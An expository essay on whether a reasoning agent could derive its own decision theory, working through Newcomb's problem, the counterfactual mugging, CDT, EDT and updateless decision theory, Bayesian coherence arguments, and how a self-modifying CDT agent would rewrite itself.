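# Could a reasoning agent derive its own decision theory? Bayesian and Gödelian arguments

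## What would it mean for an agent to derive its own decision theory?

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among an agent's options, given its beliefs and goals. An agent is anything that has beliefs and goals and can act on them, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Philosophers have proposed several such rules. In everyday choices they nearly always select the same option, but in some thought experiments they select different ones, and the agent's winnings then depend heavily on which rule it follows.

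Someone who wants an agent to choose well could work out the right decision rule and supply it, but this may be unnecessary. An agent with a bad rule does badly by its own standards, and a clever one might notice this and fix the rule itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) raises this as an objection to its own line of research: why should the programmers of an intelligent system work out decision theory when the system could do it for them, since choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision? The paper replies that the agent would judge every candidate replacement by the rule that needs replacing, and so might settle on one that is still defective. How widely this reply applies depends on what "derive" means and what the agent starts with.

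Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome; in the examples below, one dollar counts as one unit. The prior is the agent's set of probabilities before it takes an observation into account. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a ticket with a one in ten chance of paying $50 has an expected utility of 5. Updating means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed, and using those to choose.

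A policy is a complete plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. With two possible observations (rain or no rain) and two actions (umbrella or no umbrella), there are four policies, including bad ones such as carrying an umbrella only when it is dry. It usually makes no difference whether the agent picks the best policy in advance or looks outside first and then picks the best action, but the interesting cases are those where it does.

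### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known of these thought experiments, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses the following version. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor that has been right in 99% of past cases has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would one-box.

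Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the action on whose occurrence expected utility is highest. Write U for utility, A for the agent's action and O for its observation. Having observed o, an EDT agent picks the action a that maximises

E[U | A = a, O = o]

where E stands for the expected value and the upright bar for "given that". One-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, so it is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty, and is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent one-boxes.

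Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility:

E[U | do(A = a), O = o]

The operator "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models. It represents an intervention that removes every causal link into the action, fixes the action's value at a, and traces the effects. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition causes both the prediction and the choice, so the choice carries information about the box. Removing the link from disposition to choice removes that information. Let q be the probability that the million is in the box. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing 1,000,000q + 1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the CDT agent takes both boxes.

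*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) applies an older formulation of CDT to the same problem. This formulation weights each payoff by the probability of a conditional, such as "if I took one box, the opaque box would hold a million". The predictor decides whether to fill the box before the agent chooses, and causal decision theorists hold that a free choice affects only events in its own future. The probability of the conditional is therefore the probability that the box is full, and the two formulations agree.

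Professional philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose only the opaque one. An argument for EDT, known as "Why ain'cha rich?", is that its followers nearly always become millionaires in Newcomb's problem and followers of CDT almost never do. The opposing argument is that the contents of the opaque box are already fixed, and it seems bizarre to leave $1,000 behind for any reason other than the effects of doing so.

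EDT also has problems. Soares and Fallenstein describe an investor that sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the investor perfectly. He sends a demand for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or there is a scandal and the investor will refuse. The message explains this policy. If the investor pays, it can infer that there is no scandal and that it loses only $100 million. If it refuses, it can infer that there is a scandal and that it loses $150 million. An EDT agent therefore pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

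So an agent looking for a better theory could not simply move from CDT to EDT. EDT loses its advantage in a variant that MacDermott and colleagues discuss, where both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second one if it predicts that the agent will one-box on seeing it full. An EDT agent that sees the million can learn nothing more about the box from its own choice, so it takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves the second box empty. Agents of either kind win $11,000 on average, whereas an agent that had committed beforehand to leaving the $1,000 whenever it saw the million would average $990,010. Both theories arguably go wrong when the agent takes its observation into account.

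### The counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case that isolates this effect. Omega, an honest being that can predict the agent's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and the agent first learns of the arrangement after the toss.

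Judged by the prior, where heads and tails are equally likely, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Judged after the agent has updated on tails, paying is a plain loss of $100. The $10,000 belonged to a toss that came out otherwise, and Omega will not be back for another round. Had the agent known in time, Nesov observes, it could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it refused, and paying would then have been the cheaper course. But it did not know, and all that stands between Omega and the $100 is the agent's own "ritual of cognition".

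CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay, though both would have agreed if asked early enough. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this theory first appeared, explains when. An EDT agent agrees at any time before it learns how the coin fell, while a CDT agent agrees only if Omega has not yet examined it, because after that it believes it can't influence Omega's prediction. The article adds that an agent may pay under either theory if it allows for the possibility that it is itself the simulation Omega runs to make the prediction. The usual treatment of the problem sets that possibility aside.

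The figure of $4,950 does not establish that paying is rational. It ranks policies by the prior, and someone who knows that the coin fell tails may fairly ask why the prior should still count. Anyone who argues for paying has to answer that question, which is harder than doing the arithmetic.

*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a short explainer by the pseudonymous AlephNeil (2010), identifies where the difficulty can arise. An agent that forgets nothing, in a world made up of its own choices and chance events, can update as it goes and work backwards from the end of the game without losing anything. The difficulty arises when some part of the world responds to what the agent would do on making a certain observation, whether or not the agent ever makes it. Omega and the predictor in Newcomb's problem both respond in this way.

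### Two versions of updateless decision theory

An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) finds the policy that is best according to its prior, then does what that policy prescribes for its current observation. Wei Dai proposed the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a few months after Nesov's post. Soares and Fallenstein trace the general idea of choosing policies to the philosopher David Gauthier in 1994, and Christopher Meacham published a similar proposal in 2010.

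Dai pictures the agent as a program that receives one input, containing all its memories and sense data, and must return an output. The agent also has a description of the world, or of several possible worlds, as programs that call it at various points. It works out how those programs would run for each output it might return, then returns the output with the highest expected utility. In the counterfactual mugging, what the agent returns for the input "tails" affects both outcomes of the coin toss, because Omega receives this output on tails and acts on a prediction of it on heads. The agent returns "pay" without ever eliminating the heads branch and rescaling the remaining probabilities.

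An updateless agent still uses what it observes, since a policy is a plan for responding to observations. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns a score for accuracy. The best policy is to state the share of red balls among those left. After one red ball is drawn, the agent states 4/9, and after two it states 3/8, as an agent that updates would. The two methods agree here because the draws do not depend on what the agent would have stated after a different sequence of draws.

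For the exact definitions, write π for the agent's own policy, so that π(o) is the action it takes on observing o. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give Dai's original version, now known as UDT 1.0, in essentially this form: on observing o, take the action a that maximises

E[U | π(o) = a]

with the expectation taken by the prior. Compared with the formula for EDT, the condition O = o has gone. The observation survives only inside the statement "on observing o, I do a". For the mugging, the condition π(tails) = pay gives $4,950 and the condition π(tails) = refuse gives zero.

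UDT 1.0 is flawed because it optimises one action at a time. Demski and colleagues show this with a red button and a green one. An experimenter asks the agent to press one, erases its memory of the press, then tells it that this is the second round and asks it to press again. The agent, which knows the terms throughout, receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Because the experimenter announces the second round, the agent observes something different each time, so UDT 1.0 chooses each press separately and treats the other as uncertain. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to its other press being green, regardless of what it presses now. Pressing green then has an expected payoff of 10q dollars and pressing red 5(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is below one third. An agent that expects itself to press red will therefore do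 so both times and receive $5 instead of $10. If the two rounds looked identical, the problem would not arise, because a single choice would determine both presses.

Dai noticed failures of this kind and in 2010 published a correction, UDT 1.1, which optimises the whole policy at once. The agent finds the policy f that maximises

E[U | π = f]

and then takes the action f(o). With the two buttons it compares four policies, worth $10, $5, nothing and nothing, and presses green twice. The correction has a cost in computation. Two actions and thirty possible observations already make more than a billion policies, and Demski and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a powerful agent that settles every one of its choices in a single calculation.

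Both formulas condition on the agent's policy, as EDT does, and LessWrong likewise classes UDT as closer to EDT than to CDT. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to read Dai's UDT as related to CDT, with the agent intervening on the output of a computation and therefore on every copy and prediction of it. This reading relies on logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a computation had a different output from its actual one, and nobody has a satisfactory account of them. The two readings give the same answer in the counterfactual mugging.

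### Three senses of "derive"

An agent could arrive at UDT, or any other decision theory, by choosing it, learning it or being argued into it. These are different processes, and an agent might manage one and fail at the others.

An agent derives a theory by choice when it uses its present theory to decide which theory to run from now on. Suppose a CDT agent expects Omega to examine it next week and then toss the coin. Installing a rule that pays on tails would have causal effects worth $4,950, so the agent installs it. This is self-modification, in which an agent changes the rule that will produce its later actions. It requires a prior, a utility function, the means of rewriting oneself and, above all, a decision theory to begin from. The result depends on that starting theory, and the theory a CDT agent would install in itself, called Son-of-CDT, need not be UDT.

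Learning from experience requires no such deliberation. The agent's habits of choice change with the results it gets, and an observer may later find that they fit one theory better than another. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point when they write that a system's training, as well as its design, influences its decision theory. An agent that learns this way must be given a learning rule, a signal of success and a supply of cases to learn from. The kind of cases it needs depends on the theory. It can estimate the quantities in EDT's formula by watching similar agents in the same situation and recording what they saw, did and received. Estimating the quantities in CDT's formula requires an experiment in which someone outside the situation assigns actions at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. No one can yet describe, even in principle, the experiment needed for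 a theory that intervenes on the output of a computation.

An agent derives a decision theory by argument when it treats the choice between theories as an open question, as philosophers do, and accepts whichever theory the reasons support. It does not have to evaluate the candidates by the theory it currently uses. For example, a person who has always two-boxed by instinct can read the case for one-boxing and change her mind. This route assumes a logic, a standard for good arguments, and usually a few firm judgements about cases. It also assumes that the agent will act on its conclusion, but an agent could be persuaded that UDT is correct and still choose by CDT.

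An agent that derived UDT in any of the three senses would still have to get its prior and its goals from something else. An updateless agent pays Omega at even odds, but if its prior had put the chance of heads below 1 in 101, the best policy would have been to refuse. Dai's post also takes the agent's preferences as given, along with a "mathematical intuition" that supplies beliefs about computations the agent has not carried out. How to form such beliefs well is the problem of logical uncertainty, which Dai set aside as unsolved.

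The arguments over whether an agent could reach such a theory, and whether it would keep it, fall into two families, Bayesian and Gödelian. Bayesian arguments describe the agent by its probabilities and utilities, and concern what consistent reasoning about expected utility would lead it to do or become. Gödelian arguments describe the agent as a prover of theorems in a formal logic, so Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit what it can prove about itself. The difference matters in practice because research on whether agents preserve their own properties has mostly assumed agents that prove theorems, and Löb's theorem has been a serious obstacle there. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that this obstacle does not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities.

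## Do the arguments for Bayesian rationality lead to updatelessness?

A Bayesian agent has degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, and it maximizes expected utility. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have given several arguments that a rational agent must be Bayesian. If one of these arguments also implied that the agent should judge its choices by its prior rather than its updated beliefs, an agent that could follow the argument would reach UDT unaided. None of them implies this directly, but they supply the standard reason for updating, and in cases like the counterfactual mugging that reason seems to count against updating.

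### What the classical arguments establish

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Suppose an agent believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and to degree 0.6 that it will not. For each belief, the agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if that belief is true. A bookmaker can sell it both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays out, so the agent is certain to lose 20 cents. Only degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability protect an agent from such losses. A similar argument, in which the bookmaker trades both before and after an observation, supports updating.

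The Dutch book argument treats a degree of belief as a price for bets. In *Complete Class* (2018), Abram Demski objects that believing something differs from being willing to bet on it, and that a loss in a hypothetical game gives an agent no practical reason to change its decisions. On this view, a Dutch book illustrates an inconsistency in someone's beliefs but doesn't show that the inconsistency does any harm.

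Cox's theorem assumes that a real number can represent how plausible a statement is, and that the plausibility of a compound statement depends in a consistent way on the plausibility of its parts. Given some technical conditions, the only measures that satisfy these assumptions are probabilities or rescaled versions of them. One commenter on Scott Garrabrant's *Bayesian probability is for things that are space like* (2018) describes the result as the unique extension of propositional logic to uncertainty, but concedes that some of the assumptions are controversial. The theorem concerns only belief and involves no bets, acts or utilities, so followers of CDT, EDT and UDT can all accept it.

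John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) took probabilities as given and derived utilities. Their theorem is about preferences between prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, states four axioms for such preferences:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
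- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, then it prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble with the same odds between B and C, whatever C is.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Leonard Savage (1954) derived the probabilities as well. According to *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (2025), both sets of axioms guarantee a utility function on consequences, and Savage's also guarantee a subjective belief about the state of the world.

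The usual argument for having preferences that satisfy the axioms is that an agent whose preferences violate them will make a series of choices that is certain to leave it worse off than it could have been. For example, someone who prefers strawberry ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to strawberry will pay a little for each swap and end up with the flavour they started with. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz examines this "money pump" argument in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* (2022), and Demski objects to it for the same reason as to Dutch books.

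Demski prefers the complete class theorem, a result from statistics that needs no adversary. It assumes finitely many possible worlds and acts, with a fixed loss for each act in each world. A decision rule chooses an act for each observation, possibly at random. One rule is a Pareto improvement on another if its expected loss is no higher in any world and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule is a Pareto improvement on it. According to the theorem, every admissible rule minimises expected loss under some prior.

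Suppose there are two worlds and three acts, with payoffs of (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1). No prior favours the first act, because under any prior at least one of the others has an expected payoff of 5.5 or more. The first act is also inadmissible, since choosing between the other two by a fair coin toss yields an expected 5.5 in both worlds. The general proof is geometric. The results achievable by mixing rules form a convex set, and the results that would improve on an admissible rule form another. The two sets do not overlap, so a flat surface separates them. The direction perpendicular to that surface gives a weight to each world, and these weights, scaled to add up to one, are the prior.

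The commenter jessicata pointed out that the theorem shows how to rationalise a choice after the fact, not how an agent generates it, and Demski basically accepted this criticism. She also found that the prior may have to be dogmatic, assigning some worlds zero probability. For example, if an agent must state the probability of heads and is penalised for inaccuracy, always stating zero is admissible because nothing does better if the coin lands tails.

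These arguments settle much about how an agent's beliefs and preferences must fit together, but they leave its prior and goals almost entirely open. They also don't settle how to interpret "if I did this", on which CDT and EDT differ, or whether the agent should evaluate single acts or whole policies.

### When updating and planning agree

The proof that judging acts and judging policies usually lead to the same choices also shows when they do not. Write P(o) for the prior probability of observing o, and E[U | o, a] for the expected utility of act a given that observation. Assume that the payoff after o depends only on the act taken after o, and that the agent's policy has no bearing on how likely o is. The value of a policy π, judged by the prior, is then

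Σ P(o) E[U | o, π(o)]

where the sum runs over all observations. Each term contains just one of the policy's acts. Since a policy can combine acts in any way, the agent can change the act for one observation without affecting any other term, and the sum is largest when every term is as large as it can be:

max over π of Σ P(o) E[U | o, π(o)] = Σ P(o) [max over a of E[U | o, a]]

The left side describes an agent that chooses a whole policy in advance, and the right side describes one that waits for its observation, updates, and picks the best act. The two agents act the same way except where there are ties or observations with zero probability.

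Suppose the chance of rain in the umbrella example is 0.3. Carrying an umbrella is worth 6 if it rains and 8 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. The best of the four policies is to carry it only in the rain, which has an expected value of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.8. An agent that looks out of the window and then decides will follow this policy without considering it.

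Economists call this agreement between earlier plans and later choices dynamic consistency. Siniscalchi (2011) describes how Bayesian updating ensures it, as long as the agent's attitude to risk stays the same. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, formally proves how it relates to expected utility and updating. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating. They also remark that economists usually treat a series of choices as equivalent to a single choice that the agent makes at the start and is then committed to. This is very close to how UDT treats every choice.

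### When a predictor links the branches

Omega breaks the assumption about payoffs. What the agent receives on heads depends on what it would do on tails, so the value of a policy becomes

Σ P(o) E[U | o, π]

with the whole policy π where the single act π(o) used to be. The agent can no longer improve one term while leaving the others alone. In the mugging, let x be 1 if the agent pays on tails and 0 if it refuses. The policy is worth 0.5 × 10,000x on account of heads and −0.5 × 100x on account of tails. An agent that has updated on tails considers only the second term and sets x to 0. Taking each branch at its best, one would add half of $10,000 to half of nothing and get $5,000, but no policy earns this, because the two branches need different values of x.

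Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes violates the other assumption. The payoff depends only on what the agent sees and does, but the probability that the agent sees a full box depends on what it would do if it saw one. P(o) becomes P(o | π), and again the maximum over policies does not split into a separate maximum for each observation.

So an agent can reach updatelessness by Bayesian reasoning, without being given UDT. It can use the prior it already has to work out that the policy of paying is better than the policy of refusing. If its reason for updating was to carry out the plan its prior ranks highest, it now has the same reason not to update.

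However, the agent may also have updated because it accepted what economists call "consequentialism", the principle that choices after an observation should ignore whatever the observation has ruled out. Galanis (2019) notes in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* that consequentialism and dynamic consistency are both compatible with expected utility and Bayesian updating, but that an agent sensitive to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty to which it cannot attach definite probabilities, has to give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. An agent facing Omega is in a similar position even with definite probabilities, since it gives up consequentialism if it pays and dynamic consistency if it refuses. The calculation shows that the agent can't keep both principles, but it doesn't show which one the agent should give up.

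### Do the classical frameworks cover these cases?

In Savage's framework, an act is a function from states of the world to consequences, and the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act chosen. Newcomb's problem is hard to fit into this framework. If the states are "the box is full" and "the box is empty", two-boxing yields $1,000 more in both, but the predictor's record makes it doubtful that these states are independent of the choice. If the states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff. Savage's axioms do not determine which states to use, and choosing them more or less amounts to choosing between CDT and EDT.

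The counterfactual mugging fits better, as long as the options are policies, because the coin is independent of what the agent does. An agent that obeys the axioms, considers heads and tails equally likely, and values only money, in proportion to its amount, must then rank paying above refusing. Savage's "sure-thing principle" doesn't allow an agent that has seen tails to ignore heads, because it applies only to options that have the same consequences on heads, and paying and refusing do not. Savage's axioms are therefore consistent with paying, but they are also consistent with refusing if the agent sets up the problem after the toss, with tails as the only state.

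A more recent theorem has a similar limitation. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) concerns a leader that must appoint a successor, which then faces one of several situations at random. The leader is reflectively stable if it picks a successor that would act as the leader would, whenever one is available. If its choices also depend only on the list of lotteries on offer, it must maximise expected utility. The proof needs no money pump, but it assumes that the choice of successor doesn't affect the chance of each situation. That assumption fails with Omega, which gives better situations to successors that would pay.

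Updatelessness may also undermine the case for expected utility, which UDT's own formula uses. Bales mentions a suggestion by Garrabrant that the exploitation argument for expected utility fails under a particular rival to CDT and EDT. The axiom most at risk is independence, because the money pump for it works on an agent that changes its plan when it learns how part of a gamble has turned out. An updateless agent keeps to its plan, so it could rank policies by some rule other than expected utility without being exploited in this way.

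Demski's version of the complete class theorem assumes that loss depends only on the world and the act, which rules out predictors like Omega. If the loss in each world can depend on the whole policy, then in the counterfactual mugging, paying is better in the heads world and refusing is better in the tails world. Neither policy is a Pareto improvement on the other, so both are admissible, and refusing is the best policy under any prior that gives tails a high enough probability. We can conclude at most that an agent that refuses behaves as though it had started with a different prior.

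A symmetrical variant, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, is a harder case for agents that update. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other side. An agent that pays on both sides is certain to get $9,900. An agent that updates sees, once the coin has landed, that paying on that side gains it nothing. Unless it treats its answer on one side as evidence of its answer on the other, it refuses either way and gets nothing. The policy of paying does better than the policy of refusing however the coin lands, so no prior over the coin favors refusing.

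People disagree about whether Pareto improvements are a good guide in such cases. Garrabrant points out that the standard justifications of Bayesian probability concern facts that the agent's beliefs do not affect. If beliefs about those facts are not Bayesian, some other set of beliefs would predict better in every world. This comparison makes less sense when the agent's beliefs help to determine the facts. Garrabrant's example is the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence", which is true if the agent assigns it a low probability and false if the probability is high. One commenter replied that a Bayesian can handle such cases by including the agent in its own model of the world.

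Demski discussed Garrabrant's doubt with another commenter, cousin_it, who had proposed giving the agent a utility function over "combined outcomes" instead of probabilities. Each combined outcome specifies what happens in every possible world, so the agent never has to update. Demski replied that this proposal still seems to depend on Pareto-type arguments, which Garrabrant claims fail once one correctly accounts for the agent's control over certain things. Demski was not sure that this claim made sense, and left open whether the complete class theorem can work with self-referential sentences. Bargaining offers one hint that the theorem may need changing, since an agent may do well to reject a deal that benefits everyone if accepting it would reward another agent's unfair demands.

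### The best policy and the rational act

Even if paying is the best policy, it may not be rational to pay once the coin has landed tails. Schwarz makes a similar point in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a critique of functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure had one output or another, and so takes account of everyone who predicts that procedure.

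In Schwarz's main example, the agent has committed an indiscretion that would ruin it if made public. A blackmailer who is very good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay demands $1. The agent knows it will never face such a situation again. Under FDT, it should refuse, because agents that refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since the blackmail is already happening and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He accepts that it can be better to have the disposition to refuse, but he thinks this is a case where an irrational disposition is beneficial and the rational act is still to pay the dollar.

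FDT's defenders reply that their agents end up richer. Schwarz answers that this depends on how one measures success. Among agents facing the blackmailer, those that pay do far better. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how often each kind of agent is blackmailed, as an engineer would when designing an agent for a whole lifetime. Even the engineer could instead build a CDT agent that cares about other people or is too proud to give in to threats.

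The commenter artifax defended FDT by arguing that an FDT agent never faces blackmail if the predictor is infallible, so the situation in which it loses is impossible. If the predictor is merely reliable, artifax argued, the situation is rare and FDT still wins on average. Schwarz agreed that selfish agents do better on average with FDT, but denied that this is the right test. He would compare the theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems arose, though he admitted he could not prove that his test was better. Another defender, dxu, argued that an agent that seems to face blackmail may be only a hypothetical version of itself in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that its choice determines whether it is real. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

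In the mugging, the test that averages over everything that might have happened favours paying, while the test that takes the situation as given favours refusing. An agent that asks which theory performs better must therefore first decide whether to judge performance before or after updating, which is the question it was trying to answer. So the Bayesian arguments give the agent no independent reason to use its prior for a choice it makes after updating.

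### How much can "winning" settle?

Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni argue in *Winning isn't enough* that choosing whichever decision theory wins, as people who work on these theories often suggest, gives very little guidance. Dutch books, money pumps and the complete class theorem show at most that an agent should avoid dominated strategies, which are certain to turn out worse than some alternative. An agent that avoids them behaves as if it had some prior and some utility function, but that prior may have nothing to do with what the agent believes, and the agent need not have calculated any expected utilities. It could even use imprecise probabilities to rule out some plans, choose among the rest on other grounds, such as moral rules, and still avoid sure losses.

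Clifton and DiGiovanni think other definitions of success do no better. Some learning methods are guaranteed to do well in the long run, but only if the agent gets unlimited attempts and no mistake is irreversible. A good track record is evidence only if whatever produced past success is still operating, and judging that takes beliefs the record cannot justify by itself. They conclude that an agent also needs principles that do not come from performance, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. They also mention what the philosopher Brian Hedden calls time-slice rationality, the view that a person at different times counts as different decision-makers, so the later one has no obligation to spare the earlier one a sure loss. Someone who holds this view could accept that updating leads to a sure loss in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma and still see nothing irrational in either refusal.

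Bales reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He considers an argument that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility because competent systems will not let others exploit them. One difficulty is that no one has found an exploitation argument for continuity. The nearest thing is the case of an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some bad outcome, a penny to avoid a 0.01% risk, and so on for ever smaller risks. This behaviour is peculiar, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. Elliott Thornley, more sceptical still, denies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that any theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or be liable to pursue dominated strategies.

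Making an agent unexploitable also takes effort that its designers could instead use to make it better informed about, say, financial markets, and calculating expected utility exactly is intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail. Exploitable preferences do harm only if someone knows about them and can take advantage, and a determined adversary could use fraud or threats instead. Bales points out that many companies survive in competitive markets even though their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. He expects pressure towards something like expected utility maximization, strongest in situations that come up often or where exploitation is a serious risk.

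His remaining objection, which bears most directly on updatelessness, is that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. An agent that pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple may value different things at different times. Similarly, an agent that pays Omega could be a CDT agent that cares about keeping to plans it would have made. Unless we know what the agent wants, requiring it to maximise expected utility rules out neither paying nor refusing.

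### Four motivations for acting updatelessly

An agent might have other reasons to act as UDT prescribes, even if good performance does not require it to be updateless. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* distinguishes four such reasons for an agent that isn't already updateless. They support different conclusions, and only one is a derivation of a new decision rule from the agent's own theory and prior.

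One reason to pay is the suspicion that the agent is itself the simulation behind Omega's prediction. This can lead even a CDT agent to pay without any earlier commitment, but such an agent keeps updating throughout and pays only because of what it believes about where it is. The reasoning may also fail if Omega uses a rough simulation that chooses differently from the original, or simulates a version of the agent with another goal. For example, an agent that wants paperclips might have a simulated counterpart that wants staplers, and a CDT agent in either position would have no reason to help the other. The suspicion is also in tension with the stipulation that Omega is honest.

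Another agent might care about the heads world for its own sake, perhaps because it thinks that world exists. If it follows EDT and treats its choice as evidence about what happens there, it will pay, even if it had no chance to prepare. An orthodox CDT agent will not. This argument for paying relies on unusual goals, so it only works for agents that already have them.

Someone may also arrive at UDT by eliminating the alternatives. They may reject CDT because it two-boxes, EDT because it pays up in the scandal case, and both because they depend on contested ways of reasoning about one's own location among possible observers. The essay attributes most of the strength of the case for UDT to this last objection. The argument as a whole is philosophical, and its premises are verdicts about cases and methods that an agent could reasonably dispute. It also gives the agent no way to choose its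 prior, and a bad prior can do serious damage.

The remaining motivation for updatelessness is commitment. An agent with some theory X expects to face problems that it can't list in advance. By the standards of X, it does well to commit now to acting as it would have wanted to commit had it known about them. The result is Son-of-X. This argument relies only on the agent's own theory and prior, and the agent compares policies while it still believes that prior. Schwarz's objection does not apply to this step, because the agent makes the commitment now for benefits that are still to come. But the agent gains no reason to pay if it first hears of Omega after the coin has landed and has never made such a commitment. Whether it pays can also depend on the theory it starts from. If Omega made its prediction before the agent committed itself, Son-of-EDT can still find a reason to pay, whereas Son-of-CDT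 will refuse.

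## What would an agent that starts with a flawed decision theory turn itself into?

Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that it will face Newcomb's problem on Friday, and that the predictor will examine it on Wednesday. If the agent can bind itself on Monday to taking only the opaque box, the predictor will discover this on Wednesday and put the million in that box. The commitment causes the agent to get the million, so a CDT agent makes it. Schwarz calls this uncontroversial. He uses "committing" to mean turning one's later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything.

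An agent that can't modify itself may have to hire someone to constrain it. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a CDT agent that pays $100, before Omega arrives, for an assistant to stand nearby and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. If it unexpectedly got the chance after Omega left, the agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even if it believed that Omega had foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. Its goals stay the same throughout, but it pays first to constrain its later choice and then to remove the constraint.

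Rewriting its own program would be easier, and a CDT agent would choose to become Son-of-CDT. This successor one-boxes on Friday, but it is not an EDT agent. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) shows the difference with a gene that makes people both fond of chewing gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses. Gum protects carriers of the gene, 89% of whom die if they chew it and 99% if they don't. Choosing to chew is evidence of having the gene, but a CDT agent has no reason to commit itself to avoiding gum, however much notice it gets, because the commitment would not change its genes.

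Yudkowsky proposes timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, in the same paper. According to its abstract, a CDT or EDT agent that could modify itself would choose to imitate a timeless agent "on a large class of problems". That class has a definite boundary for a CDT agent.

### A rewrite at 7am

The following case adapts an example from Arbital. At 7am, a CDT agent gains the ability to rewrite its program. Later that morning it will play Newcomb's problem once against each of two predictors that never make mistakes. One scanned the agent at 6am and the other will scan it at 8am. Each fills its opaque box if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box against it. The agent knows all this and will know which predictor it is facing.

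Let q be the probability, in the agent's view, that the 6am predictor's box will contain the million. The agent regards q as beyond its influence, because nothing it does at 7am can affect a scan made at 6am. It does expect its new program to affect the scan at 8am. It can choose among four rules:

| Rule installed at 7am | Value in dollars, as a CDT agent calculates it | Actual winnings |
|---|---|---|
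| Two-box against both | 1,000,000q + 2,000 | $2,000 |
| One-box against the 6am predictor only | 1,000,000q + 1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One-box against the 8am predictor only | 1,000,000q + 1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One-box against both | 1,000,000q + 1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

Whatever q is, the agent calculates that it does best by one-boxing against only the 8am predictor. It therefore wins $1,000 from the 6am predictor and $1,000,000 from the 8am predictor, while an agent that one-boxed against both would win $2,000,000.

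The agent loses the other $999,000 even though it knows that the 6am predictor foresaw the rewrite and everything that followed from it. It matters to the agent whether the predictors gathered their information before or after 7am, but not when they fill their boxes, which they could both do at 9am.

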